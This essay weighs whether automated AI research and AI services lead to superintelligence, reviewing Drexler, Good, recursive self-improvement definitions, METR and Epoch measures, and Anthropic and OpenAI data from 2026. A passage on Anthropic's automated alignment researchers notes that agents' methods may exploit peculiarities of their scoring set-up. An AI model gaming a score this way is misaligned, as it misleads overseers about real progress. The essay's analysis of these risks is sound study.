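# Do trends in AI research automation and AI services lead to superintelligence?

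## What is claimed about the two trends?

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build better AI by writing code, running experiments, analysing results and choosing what to try next. An AI service is a task, or a set of tasks, that an AI system performs for a user, a firm or another program. Examples include machine translation, internet search and tuning another program's settings. AI systems have taken on more of both kinds of work since the 2010s. One proposal is that these trends lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance in practically all cognitive work.

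Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, made that proposal while at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he expected both trends to continue, "potentially bridging the gap between current and superintelligent-level AI capabilities".

He also advised forecasters to base their projections on the two trends, extrapolating from what AI developers are visibly doing instead of reasoning from the idea of a perfect artificial mind. He added that they should consider any break in trend in the context of these trends. If a new learning method arrived in a world full of capable AI research tools, developers would be ready to build it into everything at once, and people could respond with whatever AI-based defences they already had. The advice is sensible, but it leaves the claim hard to test as it stands, because both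 smooth growth and a sudden jump would fit it.

### The argument from "all human tasks"

Drexler's case for the research trend is a short deduction:

1. By hypothesis, advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all human tasks, bit by bit.
2. The AI research tasks that nobody has yet automated are human tasks.
3. So advances in AI will let people automate and speed up all AI research tasks too.

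The deduction is valid, and step 2 is true almost by definition, because a completed task that no machine did must have been done by a person. The conclusion therefore depends on step 1, which Drexler marks as an assumption with the words "by hypothesis". He does not argue for it there, but presents it as what follows from taking advanced AI seriously. In a talk also called *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2018) told a story that makes a similar point. A senior person at the AI laboratory DeepMind had said that one labour-intensive part of AI development, choosing a network's training settings, would always need human judgement. Drexler asked him whether he took AI seriously. DeepMind then published a method that beat people at that task.

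It is a good story, but it concerns only one task. Someone who thinks machines will never be much use at deciding which problem deserves a year of work can accept the logic and still reject step 1. The deduction is also somewhat circular, since "all human tasks" already includes AI research. It does rule out believing both that AI will eventually do everything people do and that AI research will stay exempt until a special self-improving machine comes along. Drexler was arguing against that combination of beliefs. He thought that waiting for such a machine had encouraged both scepticism and complacency.

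Drexler said explicitly that his model assumes nothing about how fast or in what order research tasks are automated, so it is equally compatible with a process that takes five years and one that takes fifty. The conclusion also doesn't specify an end point. He wrote of "asymptotically" complete automation, but when an audience member asked what that meant, he conceded that he was probably abusing the word. He meant that AI would perform a growing range of tasks with growing skill in each, up to some arbitrary limit.

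This conclusion falls short of superintelligence, partly because speeding up tasks is different from speeding up progress. If AI instantly did nine tenths of the work on a project and people did the last tenth at their old pace, the project would take a tenth as long, and improving the automated part further could not shorten it. A large training run also occupies its chips for weeks, whether a person or an AI launched it. Drexler wrote that automation could raise the yield of AI progress per unit of human effort "without obvious bound", but that ratio would climb without limit even at AI's present rate of improvement if human effort shrank to nothing.

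The other gap is that nothing in the three steps takes performance above human level, since a task counts as automated if a machine does it as well as a person, but faster. To fill this gap, Drexler relied on the feedback between his two trends. Each automated piece of research is itself a service, and AI services could include developing new services. He called the end state "comprehensive AI services", a collection wide enough to cover any task, including creating any service still missing. He expected this development to continue past human ability because he saw no obvious place for it to stop, but that does not show that it will not stop.

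### Good's machine

The older picture comes from the British statistician Irving John Good. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

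Good and Drexler both start from a statement about all intellectual work and observe that AI design falls under it. Good attributed the ability to do this work to a single machine that exceeds everyone at everything before the explosion begins, whereas Drexler spread it over many tools and teams. Inventing a training algorithm, building a benchmark (a standard test for AI systems), searching for a better network design and designing a chip are separate, loosely connected jobs, and none of them requires a system that can do everything. AI technology improves as a whole, without a single "self" doing the improving. The process might produce a self-rewriting agent (an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, using tools and choosing its own actions), but it does not depend on having one. Drexler thought that putting all of AI development into one agent would only make the job harder.

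Good expected the best intellectual work to come from people and computers in very close partnership until the machine existed. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes his idea to be about feedback in technological development, which need not involve one program rewriting its own code. But Good also imagined a machine that improved itself "out of all recognition" by acquiring new equipment, and later writers mostly took up that image.

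The difference affects how progress can be measured. In Good's account, most of the interesting events happen after a threshold is crossed. In Drexler's, automation arrives in pieces that outsiders can count, and he called it a leading indicator of technological acceleration. However, Good's machine can design a better machine by definition, since it is better than people at everything, while a patchwork of tools that covers 60% of research tasks might not be able to.

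Even for Good's machine, "unquestionably" was too strong. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early theorist of AI risk, noted that many people had come to question Good's claim. He reframed it as a question about growth rates, asking how much each round of investment in thinking improves thinking. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economists Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) made the objection precise: a machine able to design its successor need not set off an explosion if each new idea is harder to find than the last, or if some other input runs short.

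### Competing meanings of "recursive self-improvement"

This feedback is usually called recursive self-improvement, but people often mean different things by the term. In *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, the economist Tom Cunningham (2026) listed the competing definitions from Good onwards and found that writers coined most of the terms and never used them again.

In its narrowest sense, recursive self-improvement means that an AI system rewrites the algorithm it runs on. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen traces this sense to Yudkowsky's 2008 writing and objects to applying the term to AI systems that do AI research. A language model that helps engineers train the next model is not rewriting its own algorithm in the way Yudkowsky described.

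Most current usage of the term is broader. METR, a research organisation that measures what advanced AI systems can do, sorts usage by how strong the feedback has to be. Some commentators, including Elon Musk, apply the term to any feedback from a model's abilities to the improvement of models. The researcher Nathan Lambert requires feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve the term for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has also described a "prosaic" version, in which the productivity of AI laboratories merely compounds, alongside this "maximalist" one.

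Under the loosest of these definitions, the claim is already true but nearly trivial. Cunningham et al. observe that almost every technology in history has contributed to its own improvement. A laboratory could also meet one of the stricter definitions without meeting another. A fully automated laboratory might progress slowly, while a laboratory full of people with excellent tools might progress faster every year.

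Two papers from October 2026 propose tests that go beyond measuring how much AI takes part. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* reserves the phrase "autonomous recursive self-improvement" for AI systems that generate, evaluate and implement most of a series of improvements with limited human direction, and it requires anyone who claims this to say where people are still involved. *From Grind to Grasp* considers the effort each improvement takes. When system A helps build system B, there is "recursive gain" if B can then make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same resources and information. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue from B to C and from C to D, so one impressive successor is not enough.

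Cunningham and colleagues abandoned the term for technical purposes. They ask about self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI systems are enough to speed up progress in AI capabilities without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour and training compute (the computation used to train a model). They reserve "intelligence explosion" for the more extreme case in which capabilities reach infinity in finite time. This is characteristic of hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate rises with the quantity that is growing. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *From AGI to ASI*, credit Ray Solomonoff with first discussing such growth for self-improving AI, in 1985. They add that in finite natural systems friction usually slows this growth into an S-curve long before anything becomes infinite, and that nobody knows at what point automated AI research would slow. "Recursive improvement"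 covers any process in which better AI helps to produce still better AI, however strong the feedback.

### From the 2017 examples to a frontier model

Drexler supported his deductive argument with examples of automation already under way in the design and training of neural networks, most of it published in 2017. A neural network is a mathematical function with very many adjustable values, called weights. Before training starts, someone has to choose the architecture (how the parts connect), the optimiser (the rule for adjusting the weights after each error) and the hyperparameters (settings such as the size of each adjustment). In 2017 research groups reported automatic searches for all of these. Some used reinforcement learning, in which a system tries something, receives a score and shifts towards whatever scored well. By Drexler's account, one such system assembled standard building blocks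 into networks that outperformed human designs. He remarked that this had not revolutionised the world, although AI was now designing a core part of AI at a superhuman level.

A search program could find the best arrangement of parts, but researchers still had to decide which parts it could use and what counted as a good result. Drexler expected new search spaces, fundamentally new architectures and optimisation methods, and the definition of the tasks themselves to depend on human insight "for some time to come". He thought narrow automation could still matter greatly, because it would reduce the time needed to test and integrate people's ideas. Over time, people would move from technical implementation to describing what they wanted and judging the results.

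He did not foresee that large language models, the systems behind modern chatbots, would come to do most of this work. In his first look back, *“Reframing Superintelligence” + LLMs + 4 years*, he judged that the abstract model fitted reality quite well even though language models had "diverged far from anything I'd anticipated". This matters for his list of what would stay human, because a language model that writes code can at least propose something outside the fixed set of options that an earlier kind of program would search.

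Architecture search is a small part of developing a frontier model, which is one of the most capable models at a given time. Development begins with ideas, such as a change to the network, a new mixture of training data, or a different way of scoring answers. An engineer writes the code for an idea and trains small models with and without it. Many ideas fail at this point. Others help small models but not large ones, so researchers repeat the comparison at several sizes and extrapolate. The extrapolations rely on scaling laws, which are fitted curves relating a model's performance to the computation used to train it. Genewein and colleagues describe these laws as highly predictive over a limited range, with known cases where the simple versions fail. These trials use experiment compute, and laboratories often devote a large share of their chips to it.

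Next, in pretraining, the laboratory combines the ideas that survived, gathers and filters a very large body of text and other data, and trains a large network to predict what comes next in it. The run can take weeks or months on many thousands of chips. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet good at carrying out tasks, so the laboratory trains it further, much of it through reinforcement learning. The model attempts programming problems, mathematics or long jobs with software tools, a checking program or another model scores each attempt, and training makes successful behaviour more likely. Finally, staff evaluate the model by running benchmarks, testing for dangerous abilities and trying it on their own work. Their findings supply many of the ideas for the next round.

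Nearly every stage mixes human labour with machine time, and AI can take over only the labour. It may also find better methods that reduce the machine time needed for a given result. This is called a gain in algorithmic efficiency, which means that less training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that by 2026, matching GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, took one seven-hundredth of the original compute, judged by how well the model predicts text. The compute needed therefore fell by a factor of roughly two and a half each year.

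Genewein and his co-authors multiply three yearly factors, 1.5 for cheaper hardware, 2.5 for larger investment and 3 for better algorithms, and round the product down to tenfold annual growth in "effective compute". Only the algorithmic factor comes from AI software research, and people did most of that research over the decade in question. AI capabilities would therefore have risen steeply without any research automation, so a steep rise is not in itself evidence of automation.

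### What the yardsticks measure

Two measures of capability come up constantly in this debate. Cunningham and colleagues name both as common and both as flawed.

METR's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, runs a model on the same tasks, and fits a curve of roughly this form:

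p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% horizon is h, because p is one half when t equals h. If β were 1, a model with a 50% horizon of four hours would have an 80% horizon of one hour. The choice of success rate can therefore change the reported horizon severalfold for the same model.

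A model with a four-hour horizon may finish a four-hour task in minutes. It may not be able to do half of the four-hour jobs in an office, because the tasks used to measure horizons are mostly in software and related technical work, with clear goals and a way of scoring the result. Much of research, by contrast, is finding out what the goal should be. A set of tasks also cannot measure horizons much longer than its longest tasks.

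The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI, combines each model's results from many benchmarks into a single score. A single benchmark stops being informative once the best models answer nearly everything. Epoch addresses this by assuming that each model has one capability level C, that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness α, and that the model's expected score is 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))). If there is enough overlap in which models took which benchmarks, Epoch can place them all on one scale, including models that never took the same test. Genewein and colleagues consider the index a sound basis for extrapolation.

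The scale has no natural zero, so a model with double the score is not twice as capable. A single score also hides how uneven a model's abilities are, and it can only reflect abilities that benchmark authors have managed to test. This matters especially for research automation, because AI systems might quickly improve at the narrow skills needed for AI research while becoming barely more useful elsewhere, a possibility that Cunningham and his co-authors include in their models. Neither measure shows who did the research behind a new model or counts services.

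Superintelligence has no standard measure, and its definitions require quite different levels of ability. Good compared his machine with any individual person. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Cunningham quotes, required a system at least as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Genewein and his co-authors, most of them at Google DeepMind, describe a system more capable than large organisations of people, which is a much harder test than outperforming each member separately.

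Drexler objected to all of these definitions. He argued that they equate intelligence with competence, although people call a child intelligent for learning well and an expert intelligent for performing well, and AI developers routinely separate learning from performance. He was also willing to call a system superintelligent in a single domain, such as a translator that has deep knowledge of chemistry, history and human motives but only translates. By that usage, AI was already superintelligent at Go before he published, while by the usual definition it had barely begun to approach superintelligence.

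### Four questions inside one claim

"Bridging the gap" thus combines several claims that evidence can settle separately. The most basic is that both trends will continue, with AI doing a growing share of AI research and performing a widening range of tasks for people. Drexler wrote that "we can expect" this, and there are now years of records to check his prediction against.

Automation might not make AI progress faster. If chips are the scarce input, an AI system that writes most of a laboratory's code will mainly give the engineers more free time. To find out whether automation speeds up progress, researchers have to compare the rate of capability growth with its rate in an earlier period, and then separate the effect of automation from that of increased spending.

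A real speed-up could also fade. *From Grind to Grasp* cites findings by the economist Nicholas Bloom and his colleagues that research effort has risen across many industries while its productivity has fallen. Progress can still accelerate as long as the gains from more contributors working in parallel and building on shared results outweigh the growing difficulty. The acceleration would be self-sustaining if AI research could keep it up without ever more chips and people from outside. Whether it can depends on how much each gain in capability contributes to the next.

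The remaining question is whether AI that covers a wide range of tasks would also exceed human ability. A full range of services, each as good as a competent professional and far cheaper, would transform the economy but would not meet any of the definitions of superintelligence above. The answer does not simply follow from the answers to the other three questions. Services could spread everywhere at roughly human quality while research advanced slowly, and a single discovery could raise AI above human ability even if both of Drexler's trends had stopped.

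## How much AI research does AI now do?

By late 2026, AI systems wrote most of the new code at Google and at Anthropic, and they could run a well-specified experiment from start to finish. People still chose what to work on, supplied nearly all the central ideas behind new models, and decided when to scale up or stop a training run. AI did a large and growing amount of other work while a person watched and corrected it.

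Most of the evidence comes from the companies that sell AI systems. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warned that information on the subject depends almost wholly on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies. The companies choose what to count, and in several cases they use their own models to count it. Outside checks are few, although METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data between August and October 2026.

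### Writing code

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI generated more than 25% of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Google later put the share at 50%, and then at 75%. Those percentages cover everything Google builds, and only a small part of that is AI research.

Anthropic, which does little except build AI, reports in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's shared codebase in May 2026. Before Anthropic released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

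Both companies' percentages measure the share of code that AI writes, which is different from its share of engineering work. Typically a person decides what a program should do, the model writes it, and the person checks the result, yet every line is counted as the model's. The measure is also now almost uninformative, because once a model writes four-fifths of the code, the amount of direction each line needed matters more, and the percentage doesn't measure that.

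Anthropic also counts the lines of code each engineer merges per day. That number stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to climb in 2025, when Claude could run code as well as suggest it, and climbed faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. By the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

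Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of software error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge guessed that the job would have taken a person four years. No manager would have given someone that long to do it, so the fixes made the software more reliable but didn't save four years of labour.

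The quality of the code is harder to judge than the quantity. Many of Anthropic's staff thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Claude now also reviews every proposed change before it is merged. Anthropic tested this automated reviewer on old changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the claude.ai website. People still review code too, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review has become the bottleneck.

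A more useful measure is how often the model finishes a job without a person having to step in. On the most open-ended coding tasks, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer looks like, Anthropic puts Claude's success rate at 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one such case, a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude a little text and access to the computers. Claude tested one setting at a time, found the obscure debugging option responsible and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, and would normally have taken a person two or three days. One weakness of the 76% figure is that another copy of Claude decides whether each session succeeded.

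OpenAI reports much lower rates for some kinds of programming. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November 2026, found that agents working alone succeeded at 25% of jobs that involved writing code for inference and serving, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The two companies' results show that an AI system can write most of a laboratory's code and still fail at most jobs of a particular kind when nobody helps. The difference in rates is not evidence that one company's models are better, because Anthropic and OpenAI measured different tasks with different judges.

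### Running experiments

Anthropic gives every new model the same test. Claude receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 reached an average speed-up of about 3x over the starting code in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52x in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x.

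Anthropic describes this as going from very helpful to superhuman in under a year, and for this task that seems fair. But the jump from 3x to 52x looks bigger than its practical effect, because a 3x speed-up already removes two thirds of the running time, and a 52x speed-up removes 98%. The task also suits a machine unusually well, since Anthropic sets the goal, the score is a running time available within minutes, and a program catches wrong answers.

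Models have also become good at repeating other people's experiments. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results when given its code and data. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later.

OpenAI's two reports on its own researchers give the fullest view of everyday experimental work at a laboratory. The company estimates that agents' success rate without help on tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. On tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over as the models improved. This could have raised the rate, because people learn what agents are good at, or lowered it, because they start trusting agents with harder tasks.

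The rates vary widely around the averages. The table combines rates from OpenAI's summary of the study with others from two news reports on it, TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and a Russian report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Type of work at OpenAI | Agents' estimated success rate |
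|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Agents are best at monitoring, explaining and summarising, and worst at building things that other systems will depend on. A researcher who knows the subject may still find a slightly wrong summary useful, but a small error in a training environment can ruin the training run that uses it.

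Agents complete more work when people help them. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the September report, found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months had involved at least one human intervention. An AI classifier sorted the tasks and judged their outcomes, and OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcomes the classifier could not determine.

Researchers nonetheless use agents heavily. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of running time each) for each workday of human labour. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026) reports that by October usage had reached 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per calendar day, eleven times the level in May. Two thirds of researchers ran four or more agents at once at peak times.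 The median researcher's usage cost $2,400 a day at OpenAI's list prices. These figures measure consumption, so an agent that spends eight hours on the wrong approach still adds a full agent-workday to the total.

AI has taken over some of the work that people used to do. Teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours where colleagues could get help with broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but OpenAI notes that its available compute had also grown a great deal, which would allow more experiments with or without agents.

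### How long a task can AI finish?

METR's time horizon is a measure that does not depend on a laboratory's own account of its staff's work. METR's results for 50% success are as follows.

| Model | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 320 minutes |
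| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (spring 2026) | at least 16 hours |

The values in minutes come from a table that METR published in January 2026. In March, METR corrected its method, which lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. *METR Time Horizons* explains that the January edition, called Time Horizon 1.1, added tasks that take people longer and removed flawed ones. A horizon therefore depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. Anthropic still credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with about an hour and a half, while METR's revised table lists one hour.

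None of these revisions changes the direction of the trend. METR earlier estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or grew 3.3x a year. Anthropic now puts the doubling time at roughly four months, or 8x a year.

A model's time horizon is much shorter when its work must be more reliable. When METR first measured Claude Opus 4.5, on the older set of tasks, it found a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, nearly eleven times the 80% horizon of 27 minutes. On METR's curve, this ratio corresponds to a β of about 0.6, which means that success falls off slowly as tasks get longer. A model that can sometimes do a day's work therefore also fails at a fair number of half-hour tasks. This determines how much checking a researcher has to do. Handing over a long task at 50% reliability makes sense if a failure would be obvious and do little harm, but not if a wrong result could slip unnoticed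 into the next experiment.

METR regards measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. When a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, there are too few failures to estimate its 50% horizon precisely, and small changes in a handful of results can move the estimate by many hours. "At least 16 hours" is therefore a lower bound. Longer tasks would solve the problem, but they are expensive to make because skilled people must spend days on each one to establish how long it takes.

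METR's horizons also imply a higher success rate than OpenAI saw internally. With the same β of 0.6, a model with a 16-hour horizon should finish a six-hour task nearly two times in three. OpenAI's researchers, with newer models, saw agents finish tasks of about that length 35% of the time. The comparison is rough because the models and methods differ, but one would expect a lower rate at OpenAI. METR's tasks have clear goals, whereas tasks inside a laboratory involve half-documented software, colleagues' unstated preferences and goals that may shift after the first result.

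### Proposing ideas

In April 2026 Anthropic had a group of Claude agents investigate on their own whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. This question matters for AI safety because people may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than they are. The agents, which Anthropic called automated alignment researchers, proposed hypotheses, designed and ran experiments to test them, shared their findings with one another and tried again.

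Anthropic could score the results because the problem has a natural floor and ceiling. The floor is how well the weak supervisor performs by itself, and the ceiling is how well the strong model performs after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the distance between them that a method recovers:

score = (result − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Two human researchers, working for about a week, recovered 23%. The agents recovered 97% over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute.

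The agents worked for about 800 hours in total, while two researchers working ordinary hours for a week put in about 80 between them. This makes the comparison a weaker measure of ability, but it hardly matters to a laboratory, which can start more agents whenever it likes, and each agent-hour cost a little over $22. A bigger problem is that the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to models at the scale Anthropic deploys. Methods that raise a score on one set-up may exploit something peculiar to it, and hundreds of hours of searching give agents many chances to find such methods.

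People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. Anthropic calls this direction-setting the only meaningful human role in the project, but it was quite a large one. Many research problems stay unsolved for years because nobody knows how to measure progress on them, and here people gave the agents a score to maximise from the start.

An independent study from July 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* by Kirgis and colleagues, removed that advantage. It gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all of the engineering, but the original authors assessed the two results and rejected both. A repeat of one case with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

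Two cases is a very small sample, and authors may be harsh judges of someone else's answer to their own question. Stronger models have also appeared since. Even so, the result fits the pattern at the laboratories better than the 97% does. The agents could do all the programming the project required and still not produce research that the people who knew the problem best would accept.

For its November report, OpenAI asked researchers where the main ideas behind its newest models had come from. According to Infobae, those who worked on post-training (the stages after pretraining) and on safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named, for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. The pretraining researchers said the same of GPT-6 Astra, but some of them described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding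 agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said that the main idea was their own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

Such testimony is weak evidence, since people tend to remember their own part in a conversation best. It is still the clearest sign so far that AI has contributed to a central idea in a frontier model's pretraining, and it came only in the second half of 2026. Usually, as an Anthropic employee described in *When AI builds itself*, people still have the ideas, and models implement and test them perhaps ten times faster than before.

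### Choosing directions

Anthropic tested how well Claude makes the small choices of direction in research, as opposed to the few large ones. It used real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a model's unexpectedly poor score. It picked out 129 moments at which the researcher had taken an unproductive detour, showed various Claude models the session up to that moment, and asked them for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's was better.

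Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026. The sample contains only moments when the researcher went wrong, so, as Anthropic acknowledges, it can't show that the model has better judgement than the researcher in general. At more than a third of these moments, Mythos Preview did not beat a choice that had already turned out badly. The improvement between models is more informative, though a model from the same family judged the comparisons.

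OpenAI says that people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. It used Epoch AI's categories to sort the text that its researchers' agents produced into phases of research, from deciding what to work on, through designing, building, running and analysing, to communicating the findings. Agents' output grew in every phase between January and August 2026, but high-level planning remained a minimal fraction of it. OpenAI measured this output in tokens (word fragments), which are a poor gauge of influence because a decision that redirects a team for six months may fit into one sentence.

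Several OpenAI researchers said that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which ideas are worth the effort, and complained of "AI slop" that needed close checking before anyone could scale it up. One researcher thought their own judgment of ideas was still better than the agents' but had no confidence that this would last.

Anthropic doubts that this remaining human part is as decisive as it sounds. It argues that ideas as important as the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress between them comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. Models are already good at that kind of work. They might also acquire the taste they now lack, just as they learned to explain jokes.

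This argument has some merit, but it makes choosing sound easier than it is. Even in incremental research, a team must decide which of a hundred plausible small improvements to test at scale, which is expensive. A model may be able to test all hundred on small networks, but those results don't establish which will work on a large one. The evidence from 129 detours concerns the choice of the next step within a session, which may prove right or wrong within minutes or hours. Nobody has published a comparable test of decisions that take months to prove right or wrong.

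### Training a frontier model

A large training run combines these kinds of work, and mistakes in it are expensive. At OpenAI, agents now do much of the monitoring. They succeed at monitoring runs 79% of the time, their highest rate for any activity, but at launching them only 35% of the time. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising the training. OpenAI's staff still decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

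The best outside evidence about this stage comes from METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), Anthropic gave METR access to data on training and compute, the results of unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier pace, but that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the main stages of training. Research at Anthropic advanced mainly through people using AI as an assistant, although The Indian Express quotes METR as seeing "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon".

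Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic's agreement with METR let it remove non-public information, and METR says that the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. He accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. He endorsed many of METR's conclusions, and his summary of them included the limit on what AI could do alone. His acknowledgment of this limit is more credible because Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public and had little commercial reason to understate its technology.

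### Ratings of the whole job

Both companies have also tried to summarize how far automation has gone. Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude "leads", which rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August.

Anthropic counts Claude as leading a task if the task reaches AL4 on its autonomy scale, the level at which Claude can do most of the task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. None of the tasks that Anthropic measured ran with complete autonomy. The index (26%) is therefore much stricter than the share of merged code (over 80%), and the difference gives some idea of how much code Claude writes on tasks it does not lead.

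Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings. If they rated too generously, the index would overstate the share of tasks that Claude leads. If newer models rated more generously than older ones, the index would also overstate the growth, but only a very large change in leniency could make almost nothing look like a quarter. The index also doesn't measure how important the tasks are. Claude could lead a quarter of them and have little influence on the few that determine how good the next model is, which is more or less what METR found.

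In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that people can direct through clearly specified pieces of research, even ones that would take a skilled researcher several days. The company aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

OpenAI's definition of an intern is easier to meet than the title suggests. A person clearly specifies the task and provides direction, and OpenAI sets no required success rate. Its headline rates cover tasks of at most eight hours, and even on those, agents working alone succeeded about a third of the time in October, a month after the announcement. Agents needed help with more than half of the day-long tasks they completed, as an intern might. But the phrase does not mean that OpenAI could leave multi-day projects to its agents.

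OpenAI made a more formal judgement in November under its *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out how the company tracks capabilities that could cause severe harm. AI self-improvement is one of the framework's three tracked categories. In the second version, a model is "High" in this category if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what those researchers had in 2024. The next threshold, "Critical", concerns fully automated AI research. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), from July, stated that no model in that family reached High. The card for GPT-6.2 Astra stated that Astra did, but that the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol did not. OpenAI called Astra the first model it had released externally that met the threshold, which leaves open whether an internal model met it earlier.

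In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz goes through the card and the five tests behind the rating:

- finding out why real OpenAI research experiments had failed, from their code and logs;
- writing a small program that performs a calculation on an OpenAI chip faster than a reference version;
- cutting the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy;
- improving an already trained model at a specified task within a fixed budget of time and compute;
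- training a model on data from a machine-learning competition and ranking its predictions against reference solutions.

Mowshowitz singled out the third test as showing a huge jump. He thought five tests were too few to give a good picture on their own, but good enough when combined with what OpenAI's staff had seen in daily use. In all five, someone else has chosen the goal, and four are scored on improving a number. They are reasonable tests of an engineering assistant, which is all the High threshold requires, but they offer little evidence about choosing research problems.

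OpenAI also polled its researchers, and 27 of 28 preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer together with a 2024 model. This comparison is close to the definition of High. In a different survey, of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep frontier coding agents for three months. On a separate question, the median was 30% of the team's compute. These are large sacrifices, but they were hypothetical.

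Staff opinion has misled before, or at least has been given more weight than it deserved. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that the risk of catastrophe from its models automating research was very low, relying partly on a survey of how staff used them. METR (2026) concluded in May that the report did not adequately support this claim, partly because of how it interpreted the survey. In its November report METR also treated informal polls of Anthropic's employees as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into answering them.

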